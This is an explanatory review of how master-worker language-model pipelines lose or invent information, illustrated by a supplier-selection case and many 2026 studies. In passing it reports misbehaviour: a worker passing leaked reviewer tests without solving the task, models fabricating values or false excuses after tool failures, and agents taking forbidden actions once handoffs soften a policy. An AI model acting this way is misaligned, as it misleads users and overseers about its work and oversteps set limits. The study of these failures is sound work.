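# Failures of master-worker language-model pipelines: synthesis errors, poor feedback and credit assignment

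## What is a master-worker pipeline, and where can it fail?

In a master-worker pipeline, one language model splits a task into parts, hands them to other models, and writes the final answer from what they send back. The model in charge is the coordinator, also called the master, orchestrator, lead agent or supervisor. The models under it are called workers or subagents. Companies use these pipelines in web research tools and programming assistants, and to go through large volumes of logs. *InconLens* (2026), a paper on diagnosing inconsistent behaviour in such systems, counts the master-worker pipeline among the most widely used ways of organising several models.

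### Agents and their contexts

A language model reads text and produces more, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model with tools, such as a web search or a file reader. A surrounding program gives the model a list of the tools it may call. When the model writes a call, the program runs it and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another call or an answer. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a September 2025 guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Saying that an agent "decides" something is shorthand for the model writing text that the program acts on.

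A language model produces each output using only its context and what it learned in training. The context contains the instructions, the conversation so far, and every search result that the program has pasted in. Two agents can run on the same model and have no information about the task in common, because a fact in one context is absent from the other until a program copies the text across.

A model's context has a hard upper limit, which was 200,000 tokens in the system described below, but performance starts to decline well before that. Anthropic calls this "context rot". As the context grows, the model recalls its contents less accurately. Anthropic attributes this partly to the model's architecture, which relates every token to every other token, so doubling the text quadruples the number of relationships. Training data also contains more short sequences than long ones, so models get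 less practice with distant connections. The decline is gradual, and a model with a very full context still works but is less reliable at finding a particular fact in it.

### One run, from question to answer

Anthropic sells a research feature that lets Claude search the web and a user's documents before it answers. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, describes in unusual detail how the feature works.

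The coordinator first reads the question, writes a plan, and saves it to a memory outside its own context, because the system truncates any context that grows past the limit, which could remove the plan. It also decides how many workers to start. Anthropic's engineers found that agents judged this badly, so they wrote rules into the coordinator's instructions: one worker making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four workers making 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than ten workers for complex research.

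Next the coordinator writes a brief for each worker, containing the instructions and background the worker starts with. According to Anthropic, a good brief contains an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries; with vaguer briefs, workers misread the task or repeated each other's searches. The brief matters because the worker starts with a fresh context. *ODSA* (2026), a more recent system, explicitly limits each worker to the problem and its own instruction, with no view of the wider investigation.

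The workers then run in parallel, usually three to five at once. Each one searches, assesses the results, writes a better query and searches again, then returns a report when it has finished. *Subagent* (Rijo, 2026) includes this in its definition of a worker, which passes back "only a summary of its work". According to Anthropic, a worker may use tens of thousands of tokens or more and often returns 1,000 to 2,000, so the coordinator sees at most a tenth of the material.

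In the 2025 system, the coordinator waited during this stage and could not redirect a worker halfway through. The workers could not exchange findings with each other. Anthropic has since relaxed these limits in a product for outside developers, announced in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). Its workers share a file system and keep a memory of what they have done, and the coordinator can go back to them in the middle of a job.

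After the workers report back, the coordinator either starts writing or asks for more research, with new workers or a changed plan. In *Holos* (2026), a system designed for very large numbers of agents on the web, the coordinator can accept a result, order a retry if the result looks fixable, or reopen the job to other workers through an auction. If no suitable worker is available or every retry fails, the coordinator attempts the task itself.

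The last major step is synthesis, in which the coordinator writes one answer from several reports. Anthropic reserves this step for the coordinator. Its published prompts include the line "NEVER create a subagent to generate the final report", according to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarises them. The reason given there is that only the coordinator has all the reports. In ODSA, the coordinator instead chooses among complete solutions that workers wrote, rather than writing its own.

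A separate citation agent then takes the finished text and the source documents and works out which passage supports which claim. As jc-aiwiki describes the prompt, the agent may insert citations but may not change the text, even its spacing, and the system rejects its output if the underlying text differs from the original. This keeps the citation step from introducing new errors, but it also prevents the step from correcting a wrong claim or restoring a missing one.

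### Why split the work at all

One reason to use a master-worker pipeline is that workers can search in parallel. Anthropic gives the example of a request for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed to find the answer. A pipeline that divided the companies among workers found it. On Anthropic's internal evaluation of research tasks, a coordinator running Claude Opus 4 with workers running Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%.

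Anthropic designed the evaluation behind this widely cited figure, published the relative gain without the two underlying scores, and tested models that date from the first half of 2025. More importantly, the 90.2% gain does not separate the benefit of dividing the work from the benefit of doing more of it. Anthropic itself attributes the gain mostly to using more tokens. In its analysis of BrowseComp, a test of how well agents find obscure information online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised that to 95%. On this account, a pipeline does well largely because it is a practical way to process far more text than one agent would.

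Anthropic's agents used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. A multi-agent system therefore used a little under four times as many tokens as a single agent, which fits the range of 3 to 10 times for equivalent tasks in *Building multi-agent systems*, Anthropic's later guide for developers. The 2025 post reports that parallel execution cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries, compared with an earlier version of the same system that ran its searches in sequence. The later guide warns that multi-agent systems often take longer overall than a single agent, and Anthropic now presents thoroughness as their main advantage over one.

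The other big reason to split a task is that the material may not fit into one context. The software developer Simon Willison had been sceptical of multi-agent systems until Anthropic described its own. In his weblog post *Anthropic* (2025), he took the key benefit to be that each subtask gets its own 200,000-token context. Splitting can also help well before the context is full. Anthropic describes a customer support agent that has to look up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history adds more than 2,000 tokens, nearly all of them useless for the diagnosis. If a worker reads the history instead, the main agent receives only the 50 to 100 tokens it needs.

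The arrangement works because workers send the coordinator condensed reports, and the coordinator depends on them completely. Anthropic recommends this design but also describes the coordinator as an information bottleneck. *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a code review in which the worker checking security finds a flaw in the login system that is relevant to another worker's analysis of the architecture. The other worker learns of the flaw only if the coordinator recognises the connection and passes the finding on. According to the post, critical details often disappear after several such handoffs.

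### The supplier with the lapsed certificate

Suppose a company asks a master-worker pipeline to choose a supplier. The coordinator sends briefs to three workers. Worker A reports prices, and Worker B reports delivery times. Worker C checks the suppliers' safety records and reports that the cheapest supplier's safety certificate has lapsed. The final answer still recommends the cheapest supplier.

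Each worker completed its assigned task, and the coordinator had the decisive fact in its context when it wrote the answer, so the failure happened in synthesis. If the answer describes the supplier's price and delivery times favorably but doesn't mention the certificate, it contains an omission, which is the absence of a fact that a worker reported and the answer needs. If it also says that all the suppliers hold valid certificates, it contains a synthesis hallucination, which is a statement in the final answer that no report supports or that a report contradicts.

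These errors need different checks. Checking every sentence of the answer against the reports will expose the false assurance about certificates. It will not expose the omission, because every sentence left in the answer may be true and well sourced, and a citation agent would attach a good source to the price. To find an omission, one has to go through the facts in the reports and judge whether the answer needed each one. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) partly guards against omissions with a final synthesis step that checks every output field the task requested. That step would catch this omission if "certificate status" were one of the fields, but not if the request mentioned only price and delivery.

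Both definitions compare the answer with the workers' reports, whether or not those reports are correct. If worker C had found the lapsed certificate but not reported it, the information would have been lost before synthesis, and the coordinator could not have omitted it. If worker A had misread a price and the coordinator had repeated it, the answer would be false but would not contain a synthesis hallucination. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, draws a similar distinction for language models in general, between factuality hallucination, where the text conflicts with knowledge about the world, and faithfulness hallucination, where it departs from the input. A synthesis hallucination is a faithfulness hallucination in which the input is a set of workers' reports.

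The term is not yet standard, and even "hallucination" has no single definition, as Brunello (2026) points out in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, sorts agents' errors into reasoning, execution, perception, memorization and communication, with no separate category for errors in writing a final answer from other agents' work. Hoang, in *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, uses "synthesis corruption" for cases where a model garbles its tools' output while presenting it to a user, including altered values and missing rows. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, distinguish fabricated claims from claims with the wrong citation, and count neglect of relevant evidence as another kind of hallucination. Under their scheme, an answer that left out the supplier would probably count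 as a hallucination. Published hallucination rates therefore measure different things, and comparing two of them means little without checking what each includes.

A checker could still have caught the supplier error before the answer went out. Many pipelines include one, a model or program that judges an output and accepts it or sends it back. One cycle of attempt, judgement, comment and new attempt is called a feedback round. In Anthropic's tests, a separate grader working from a written rubric in its own context raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over an ordinary prompting loop. But the benefit depends heavily on what the checker looks for and what it writes back. Anthropic warns that a checker whose only criterion is whether the output is good will approve whatever it receives, and that a loop can fail to converge when the model cannot act on the comments. For example,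 the checker might return the supplier recommendation with the remark that it needs stronger support. The coordinator would then send worker A out for more quotations, and the second draft would have a longer price table but recommend the same supplier, because nothing in the remark pointed to worker C's report.

After a run fails, the company will want to know what to fix. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step responsible. Credit assignment is the related problem of dividing the reward or blame for a joint result among the agents that produced it, which developers face when they train the whole pipeline. Both start from the trace, the recorded sequence of every agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. When users complained that Anthropic's agents missed obvious information, its engineers could not tell whether bad queries, poor sources or broken tools were to blame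 until they added full tracing.

In the supplier case, a trace would first implicate the coordinator, which had the report on the certificate and recommended the supplier anyway. It might also show that the brief to worker C included no instruction to flag anything that would rule a supplier out, that worker C mentioned the lapse in the last line of a long report, and that the checker requested stronger support when it should have asked about safety. A change at any of these steps might have led to a different recommendation. The trace would list the steps in order, but somebody would still have to work out which one caused the wrong answer.

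## Why does the coordinator not know what its workers know?

A coordinator learns what a worker found only through the worker's report. *RobotUse* (2026), which describes a system where a main agent delegates subgoals to subagents, expresses the arrangement in one line:

Hᵢ₊₁ = Hᵢ ⊕ (gᵢ, ρ(hᵢ))

Hᵢ is the coordinator's history before the delegation, gᵢ is the subgoal, hᵢ is the record of everything the worker read and did, and ρ(hᵢ) is the report produced from that record. The sign ⊕ means that the system appends the subgoal and the report, but not the record hᵢ, to the history. If two workers return the same report, the coordinator cannot tell them apart, even if one consulted six official registers and the other relied on a single advertisement. The worker, in turn, sees no part of Hᵢ except the brief.

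### What the brief leaves out

By the time a coordinator writes a brief, it may have exchanged several messages with the user, opened some documents and dropped a first plan. A phrase that is clear with that context can be vague without it. In early versions of its research system, Anthropic let the coordinator give short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker looked into the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Each interpretation was reasonable, and none of the workers could notice the duplication.

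*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren et al., 2026) measures how well models write briefs, separately from whether the workers then succeed. Each of its 110 scenarios describes a team of two to six roles, such as a dispatcher, a coder and a reviewer, and lists 7 to 13 fragments of information in shuffled order. The model has to give each role exactly the fragments it needs. One fragment is a distractor, such as a tip on formatting prompts, that may help the model writing the briefs but is useless to every worker. The model does each scenario twice, once by listing the fragment numbers for each role and once by writing the briefs. A program scores the written briefs by searching for phrases distinctive of each fragment, and it agreed with human labels in 712 of 716 cases.

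A response passes only if every role gets exactly the right set. On average, 33 commercial models passed 17.2% of the time, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed 62.0%. Because one error fails the whole scenario, these pass rates understate how well the models do the job. In the listing task, GPT-5.5 included 96.2% of the required fragments but still failed 44.5% of the time.

Depending on how the team was organised, models left out background that several roles needed for 12.1% to 38.7% of the roles that do the work and 17.3% to 44.9% of the reviewers. They also gave roles information meant for others, with about 2.2 misplaced fragments per scenario on average and about one in every two scenarios for GPT-5.5. (The paper reports these as "leakage rates" of 217.9% and 49.1%, but they are counts of events, not proportions.) This extra information can do harm. For example, a coder who receives the reviewer's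 private tests can write code that passes them without solving the problem. In some briefs, the model put the instruction to read a file inside that same file, so the recipient would have to open the file to learn that it should read it.

This evidence is limited because the researchers themselves decided which role needs which fragment and never ran the workers. A capable worker might find the missing background on its own or ignore what it doesn't need.

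Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, traced one kind of missing detail through to the finished product. In their set-up, a coordinator interviews a simulated client and delegates the programming to a worker that sees only the coordinator's written instructions. The coordinator's own instructions specify that uploaded documents arrive in a field named "file_data", but in 29 of 292 builds (9.9%) the coordinator never passed that name on. In one of these builds, it told the worker that "the document text is whatever is in the input". The worker's program looked for the text under three other names, so it never read the contract it was supposed to review.

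Of these 29 losses, 24 occurred in a compliance-review task, where the affected builds scored 0.18 on average and the rest 0.44. Weaker models lost the name more often, so some of that gap probably reflects the models rather than the missing name. GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8 of the 18 builds where it mattered, while Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 lost it in none of their 18. Three models were also tested with the same agent reading the specification and writing the code, and none of them lost the name. Missing field names are easy to count because a name either appears in the brief or doesn't. The coordinators also failed to pass on business rules and the client's answers, but Srivastava and colleagues could not measure most of these omissions.

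One likely cause is that models have had little practice writing for a reader with a different context. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that coordinating agents at Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, wrongly assumed they shared state with their workers and wrote overly prescriptive briefs about code they had not read in any depth. Cognition had to work specifically on each problem and had not finished by April 2026.

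### What the report leaves out

A worker's doubts often disappear when it condenses its investigation into a report. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) lists the doubts an agent may have while it searches: whether the query captured the right relationship, whether two passages conflict, whether the answer depends on one weak source. The next component usually gets the query, the results and the answer, but not the doubts. A coordinator that reads only a summary may get even less. If worker C reports that "the supplier's certificate is valid", the coordinator can't tell from that sentence whether worker C found it in a government register or in the supplier's brochure.

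Workers' debriefs can also leave out failed attempts, which other workers then repeat. In the master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) had models write programs and proofs that the programs meet their specifications in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. A coordinator sent workers in different directions, and each returned a one-paragraph debrief. New workers started without the record of what earlier ones had looked up. Even in the second round, after the coordinator had read a set of debriefs, GPT-5.4 workers made 8.2 library searches per proof attempt, compared with 5.3 for a single GPT-5.4 agent.

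With those debriefs, the GPT-5.4 pipeline solved 67.8% of 423 specifications. Yao then let the coordinator see the workers' full transcripts and resume a worker where it had stopped, and the rate rose to 81.8%. The new design also started with one worker instead of several and gave it twice as many turns, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the transcripts. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini barely improved, from 49.6% to 49.9%. A single GPT-5.4 agent that kept everything in one context solved 95.0% with the same limit of 50 model calls.

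A warning can also stay in the text but no longer read as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on office tasks with an obstacle, such as a document that nobody may send out before a security review. A reviewing model identified the obstacle correctly in every episode analysed. A second model call wrote the finding into a handoff, and a third chose an action from the handoff without access to the full policy. When the handoff stated the obstacle unchanged, the third call never chose a forbidden action. After several stages of summarising, 97.2% of handoffs no longer presented the obstacle as a binding condition, and 31.9% of episodes ended in a forbidden action. One handoff still mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality.

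The tasks were synthetic, and the experimenters varied the framing and format of the handoffs along with the number of stages, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often ordinary reports go wrong. But the same mechanism could operate in the supplier case. Worker C's finding could reach the coordinator as "certificate renewal outstanding", which is true but sounds like a routine administrative matter.

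### How small losses add up

Suppose a worker includes a given fact in its report with probability 0.9, and the coordinator carries a reported fact into the answer with probability 0.8. The fact then reaches the answer with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the answer needs ten such facts, and each is kept or lost independently, all ten reach it with probability 0.72¹⁰, or about 4%. On average 7.2 of the ten reach it, so the typical answer would look reasonably complete.

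The two probabilities are illustrative, but they show how little it helps to fix only one stage. With a flawless coordinator, the chance that all ten facts arrive would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With flawless reports and the original coordinator, it would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. For an even chance that all ten arrive, each fact would need a 93% chance of getting through both stages.

The 4% figure assumes that facts are lost independently, which is doubtful. A worker that misjudges the purpose of its task will probably drop several related facts together. This clustering leaves the average at 7.2 facts but makes a complete answer more likely, up to 72% in the extreme case where all ten facts are kept or lost together. So 4% is pessimistic for a pipeline that loses facts in clusters.

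A fact is also more likely to reach the coordinator if several workers have it. If two workers have the same fact and report independently, the probability that at least one mentions it is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. With four workers, it is 0.9999. Facts that every worker has are therefore nearly certain to reach the coordinator, while a fact that only one worker has still has a 10% chance of being left out.

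### Facts that only one agent holds

Psychologists have studied the same problem in human groups under the name "hidden profile". Each member gets some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The shared facts favour the wrong choice, and members can identify the right one only by pooling their private facts. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that these groups talk substantially more about shared facts than private ones and are significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups in which every member has all the facts.

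Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted the design to language models. They divide the facts into a shared part, which every agent sees, and an unshared part, which is split among the agents. They use a task only if an agent with all the facts solves it at least 80% of the time, and agents with partial information and no discussion solve it at most 20% of the time. The first condition rules out tasks that are too hard, and the second rules out tasks that don't require sharing information.

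Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test of this kind. Groups of four agents discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring, investment and buying property, then voted. A group succeeded if the better option won a majority. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running Claude Mythos 5 succeeded about 85% of the time, while groups on the other Claude models succeeded 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time. Four agents tossing coins would produce at least three votes for the better option in 5 out of 16 cases, or 31%, so for most of these models, groups did about as well as guessing.

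The comparison with a master-worker pipeline is limited because these agents were peers without a coordinator. Workers in a pipeline normally don't discuss or vote, so a lone dissenter has no early consensus to overcome. The 17% to 36% range is therefore not an estimate of how often pipelines fail.

The contrast with the single agent still applies to pipelines. The models could draw the right conclusion when the facts were in one context, so the groups failed because the decisive facts were not shared or were given too little weight. According to Anthropic, success required each agent to recognise that its private information was pivotal. A worker in a pipeline has to do the same and may be in a worse position to do it, because it hasn't heard from the others. Worker C can see that one supplier's certificate has lapsed but not that this supplier is the cheapest, since the prices are in worker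 A's context. To worker C, the lapse is one entry in a list of safety records, with nothing to mark it as the deciding fact.

### Should agents share everything?

The obvious response is to have agents share their full traces instead of summaries. Yan (2025) argued for this in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, an essay that developers still debate. In Yan's example, a pipeline has to build a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. One worker misreads its part and produces a background in the style of Super Mario Bros. Another produces a bird that moves nothing like the original, and the coordinator has to combine the two. Yan argues that copying the user's request into every brief would not be enough, because a real conversation has many turns and any detail in it might affect how a worker should read its task.

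Two workers running at the same time may still choose different visual styles, even with identical background, because neither can see what the other is doing. Yan writes that "actions carry implicit decisions", and those decisions can conflict. By default, the essay recommends a single agent working through the task in sequence. For tasks that outgrow one context, it suggests a separate model that compresses the history, but describes this as hard to get right.

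But full sharing brings back the problem that workers were meant to solve. Ten workers that each read 50,000 tokens would send back 500,000, which exceeds the 200,000-token limit of Anthropic's 2025 system, and performance declines well before the limit. Yan conceded in the same essay that limited context windows often rule out complete sharing. Anthropic favours isolation when a subtask produces more than about 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main task, and when there are clear criteria for what to extract. The second condition is harder to meet, and it was not met in the supplier case because nobody had told worker C what would count as important.

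In *AOrchestra*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much background a coordinator should pass down to its workers. On 50 questions from GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, they changed only the background that workers received along with their instructions. Workers got 86% right with no background, 84% with the coordinator's entire context, and 96% with background that the coordinator had selected for the subtask. The sample is small, so the advantage of selection is only five or six answers, and the other two conditions differ by one. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that more context is always better for a worker.

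Yao's thesis suggests the opposite, but it concerns information sent up to a coordinator that has to decide what to try next. What to share seems to depend more on the reader's job than on any general rule. Yan's 2026 article shows the same pattern within one company. Cognition's code reviewer works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code, partly because it reads less and partly because it has to question choices that the writer took for granted. When a weaker model asks a stronger one for advice, however, Yan recommends sharing the weaker model's full context, because a weak model is poorly placed to judge what the adviser will need.

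By then the two companies' positions had become similar. Cognition was using coordinators and workers in its own product, but still let only one agent make changes at a time. Anthropic was advising developers to split work only where contexts are truly separate. For example, different workers can research market trends in Asia and in Europe, but the same agent should plan, write and test a software feature. In an experiment that divided such software work by role, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

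That advice implies that the supplier task was badly divided. The workers were split by prices, delivery times and safety records, but the decision depends on how these combine for each supplier. With one worker per supplier, the same worker would have had both the low price and the lapsed certificate in its context, and a much better chance of seeing that the lapsed certificate undermines the low price.

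### Better briefs and reports

When splitting work between a coordinator and workers is worthwhile, the easiest improvement is to pass on verbatim anything the worker needs exactly. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the worker the interface specification as a file, which would remove the loss they measured. Shared background can be passed on the same way. In Ruan and colleagues' system, every delegation has separate fields for the instruction and the context, so the coordinator has to state the context explicitly.

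Reports can have required fields as well. In *RobotUse*, a worker returns the outcome, the reason for it, its selections, its revisions and any unresolved issues. The best evidence that fields help comes from Sun, Wang and colleagues, who repaired their damaged handoffs by inserting four items: a label saying that the action must stop, the condition still to be met, who can resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. The next agent then recognised the obstacle in 99.2% of cases, up from 6.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. The label had the largest effect. Without it, recognition reached only 40.6%, whereas leaving out any one of the other three items kept it above 90%. For worker C, this would mean writing "do not recommend this supplier until it renews the certificate" instead of "certificate lapsed".

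Fields only help a worker pass on what it has already understood, and in this experiment the researchers supplied the correct content. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) studied the harder case, in which agents have to discover something before they can pass it on. The agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules that fit into 300 characters. In one setup, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played one round each and left a 300-character note for the next. After eight rounds, the chain of agents had learned about as much as the single agent had after four. Telling the note writers to record evidence, or to list what they had confirmed and ruled out, changed little.

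Giving each writer the full record of all earlier rounds, instead of just the last note and its own round, recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where the loss was greatest, with notes of the same length. Liu studied a chain of agents with no coordinator, so the result applies most directly where each summary is partly a summary of earlier summaries, as in pipelines with several layers or a coordinator that keeps a running summary over many rounds of reports.

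This is a good reason to store what workers find and have reports refer to it. Anthropic recommends that workers save their output to an external system and send the coordinator a short reference, which avoids both retelling the findings and copying long documents through the conversation. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter version for engineering work. Its handoff record lists references to the files, evidence and decisions, plus any unresolved items. The stored objects are immutable, so messages between agents cannot overwrite them, and the recipient must recheck the evidence before relying on it.

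A reference preserves the evidence, but the coordinator still has to choose which files to open, and it bases that choice on the report. If worker C reports that the safety records are in order apart from some minor points, the coordinator has no particular reason to read the file with the lapsed certificate, even though opening it would take only one tool call.

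## What is lost or invented when the coordinator writes the answer?

The final answer can be wrong even when the reports contain everything the coordinator needs. It may omit information, contain synthesis hallucinations, or accurately repeat a false claim from a report. All three look to a user like a fluent answer with a mistake in it, but their causes differ.

### A rule that only one branch carries

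To measure omission, Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCOLLABBENCH*, planted strings that a program could search for. Their benchmark has 900 tasks in software engineering, data engineering and DevOps, which is the work of deploying and running software. In 232 of the tasks, one agent starts with an unusual string, such as DATASOURCE_CRM_API_V5, that the rest of the team should pass on unchanged. A program searches every agent's output and records how far the string got:

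durability = deepest layer where the string appears ÷ deepest layer in the team

The first agent is in layer 0, so in a chain of three agents, a string that reaches the second agent but not the third scores 1/2.

The tasks use five layouts. In a linear chain, each agent passes its output to the next, and in a branching tree, one agent feeds several others. In a fully connected layout, every agent receives input from every other agent. Custom graphs contain loops. The converging layout, in which several agents send their outputs to one agent that writes a combined result, is the closest match to a coordinator writing an answer from reports.

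All four models in the study did worst in the converging layout. With GPT-4.1 mini, average durability was 49% there, compared with 76% in a linear chain and 100% in the fully connected layout. Mazumder and colleagues also calculated a loss rate per step, which is how often the string was missing from the receiver's output when the sender's output contained it.

| Model | Loss per step, linear chain | Loss per step, converging layout | Ratio | Tasks where the merging agent dropped the string |
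|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 3% | 16% | 5.0 | 6 of 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 8% | 27% | 3.3 | 8 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 16% | 33% | 2.0 | 11 of 45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 40% | 65% | 1.6 | 22 of 45 |

Qwen, the best model, has the highest ratio only because it loses so little in a chain. The converging layout raised its loss rate by 13 percentage points, the smallest increase of any model; the largest was 25. The last column shows the clearest omissions, where at least one input contained the string and the merged output did not. That happened in 47 of 180 runs, about a quarter. In another 43 runs, the string either never reached the merging agent or disappeared later.

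In one of these tasks, GPT-4.1 mini had to write an implementation plan from three other agents' outputs. One output contained the string DATA-POLICY-RTN97DAYS-PII500MS, which stood for a rule to keep raw data for 97 days and replace personal details with coded values. The plan covered how the data would arrive, where the system would run and how much processor time it should use. It omitted both the retention period and the treatment of personal data, and a reviewer could not have told from the plan that a rule was missing.

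In another task, one of two inputs contained a rule, labeled a "Critical Security Constraint", that all container images (packaged software) must come from an approved private registry. The merged deployment file left the rule out. This is a counterexample to the handoff repairs by Sun, Wang and colleagues, where a label accounted for most of the effect. Their label was a statement that an action had to stop, which may be harder to treat as background.

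According to Mazumder and colleagues, layout explained 7% to 40% of the variance in durability, depending on the model. These figures compare all five layouts, including the fully connected teams and custom graphs, where the string nearly always survived because it had a direct route, so they don't isolate the effect of merging. For GPT-4.1 mini, the difference between the linear chain and the converging layout fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.058). The per-step rates are better evidence against merging, although each is based on only 37 to 96 steps.

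All four models are also small, and much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The researchers wrote each task for one layout, so they compared layouts using different tasks, although they balanced these by field and difficulty. The program counts only exact matches, so a plan that said "delete raw data after 97 days" without the identifier would count as a loss. The study doesn't show that teams with low durability did worse at their tasks.

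Mazumder and colleagues think that a merging agent compares its inputs and discards what only one contains. They didn't test this directly, for example by planting the same string in two branches. But Zhan and colleagues found a similar pattern in six research agents, including products from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. They grouped each agent's retrieved passages by meaning and ranked the groups by relevance to the question. Among the most relevant quarter, the agents did not use 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones. The gap appeared in all six agents, so they were more likely to use a point that many passages repeated than an equally relevant point from a few.

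Some preference for repeated evidence is reasonable, since ten independent sources are better than one. In the supplier case, though, all three reports would probably name the cheapest supplier and only one would mention its certificate. The calculation in the previous section gave every reported fact the same 0.8 chance of reaching the answer. If coordinators favour repetition, a fact reported by only one worker has a lower chance than that, and such facts were already the most likely to be missing from the reports.

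Zhan and colleagues also found that the agents drew mostly on material they had retrieved early, even when later material was more relevant on average. The order in which a coordinator receives reports might therefore matter too, although this study tracked searches, not workers' reports.

### Errors from retyping

A coordinator can also change a fact while copying it into the answer. Hoang measured this in a company's customer-facing AI travel agent, in a paper for an ICML 2026 workshop. The model received a list of flights from a completed search and only had to present it. The 200 trials covered 50 queries and four ways of delivering the list. In the three formats that the model wrote itself, Hoang reported that 11% to 13% of cells were corrupted. The model gave wrong times, shortened names and left out rows, and no error message appeared.

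Hoang's scoring rule gives a table zero if it has the wrong number of rows, however accurate those rows are. One long table that stops early can therefore count as hundreds of corrupted cells, so the figure of 11% to 13% doesn't show how many cells contained false values.

A follow-up, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026), compared two versions of the same agent over 24 conversations. In the first, the model received the flight records in its context and wrote out the table again after every request. In the second, a program stored the records, and the model only translated requests such as "only afternoon departures" into filter settings. The program then applied the filter and sent the rows straight to the screen. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the first version got 45.7% of 339 turns completely right, while the second got 92.3%.

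Most of the difference in accuracy came from the length of the table. Hoang asked the same question about longer and longer portions of the same tables, and the rewritten version was right 83% of the time with 5 rows and 6% with 100. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, made no mistakes up to 25 rows but was right only half the time with 198.

In 96 of the 99 failed answers Hoang examined, the values in the table were essentially all correct but the set of rows was wrong. In one conversation, the model showed 55 of 74 flights. When next asked for the afternoon flights, of which there were 11, it worked from its own shortened table and returned 45. The 19 flights missing from the first table are omissions, and presenting the other 55 as the full list would also be a synthesis hallucination. More rarely, in 25 of 943 answers, the model corrupted an identifier in an otherwise real set of rows.

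Workers' reports are usually short, so a coordinator can often retype them fairly accurately. The risk of error is greatest when the answer is itself a long list, as in Anthropic's search for the board members of S&P 500 technology companies.

### Gaps that invite invention

Hoang also found that the model made up a whole table only when the search had failed and the real table was not in its context. A coordinator is in a similar position when a worker returns nothing useful. The user still expects an answer, the table may still have a cell for the missing value, and a language model can always fill it with something plausible.

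How a tool reports a failure can strongly affect whether the model answers honestly. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values such as an account balance, forced it to call a tool, and made the tool return an unusable result. In 14.1% of 688 such cases, the model responded dishonestly, either stating a value that the result could not support or giving a false reason for declining. The rate was zero when the tool marked the result as an error, 8.1% when the result was empty, 23.3% when the value was garbled, and 45.3% when the tool reported success but replaced the value with a "redacted" marker.

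These rates include answers that passed on the unusable text as if it were the value, which is less harmful than inventing a balance. Still, a plainly empty report seems safer than one that looks complete. If worker C can't reach the certificate register and reports "safety records checked", the coordinator has to infer the failure from the missing certificate. Models do this much less reliably than they relay a failure that the tool has already marked.

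Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87% by requiring the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" on a line before its answer. An instruction to verify the result, without a named way to declare failure, only reduced them to 6.5%. Every result in the test was unusable, so the test didn't measure how often the status line would make a model reject good data. It also used tools instead of workers, but a coordinator treats a worker much as it treats a tool, and a status line adds almost no overhead. *HTN-Orchestrate* applies a version of this to syntheses. Its templates distinguish a resolved finding from one that still lacks a decisive link after every available route has been tried, and they preserve the partial evidence.

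Research agents also invent answers to questions that have none. Zhan and colleagues altered 25 solvable questions for their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, so that no answer could meet all the conditions. Google's agent correctly rejected none of them, and Grok's correctly rejected 8%. Salesforce's agent correctly rejected 80%, but it also got none of the 25 answerable questions right, so it may have declined most of the questions it received.

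Across the whole benchmark, 10% to 15% of the agents' claims had no support in anything they had retrieved. The ordinary rate is probably much lower, because Zhan and colleagues selected questions that provoke hallucinations. Their automatic claim checker was also only 87% to 95% accurate on two standard fact-checking tests, so its errors could be about as common as the unsupported claims it was counting.

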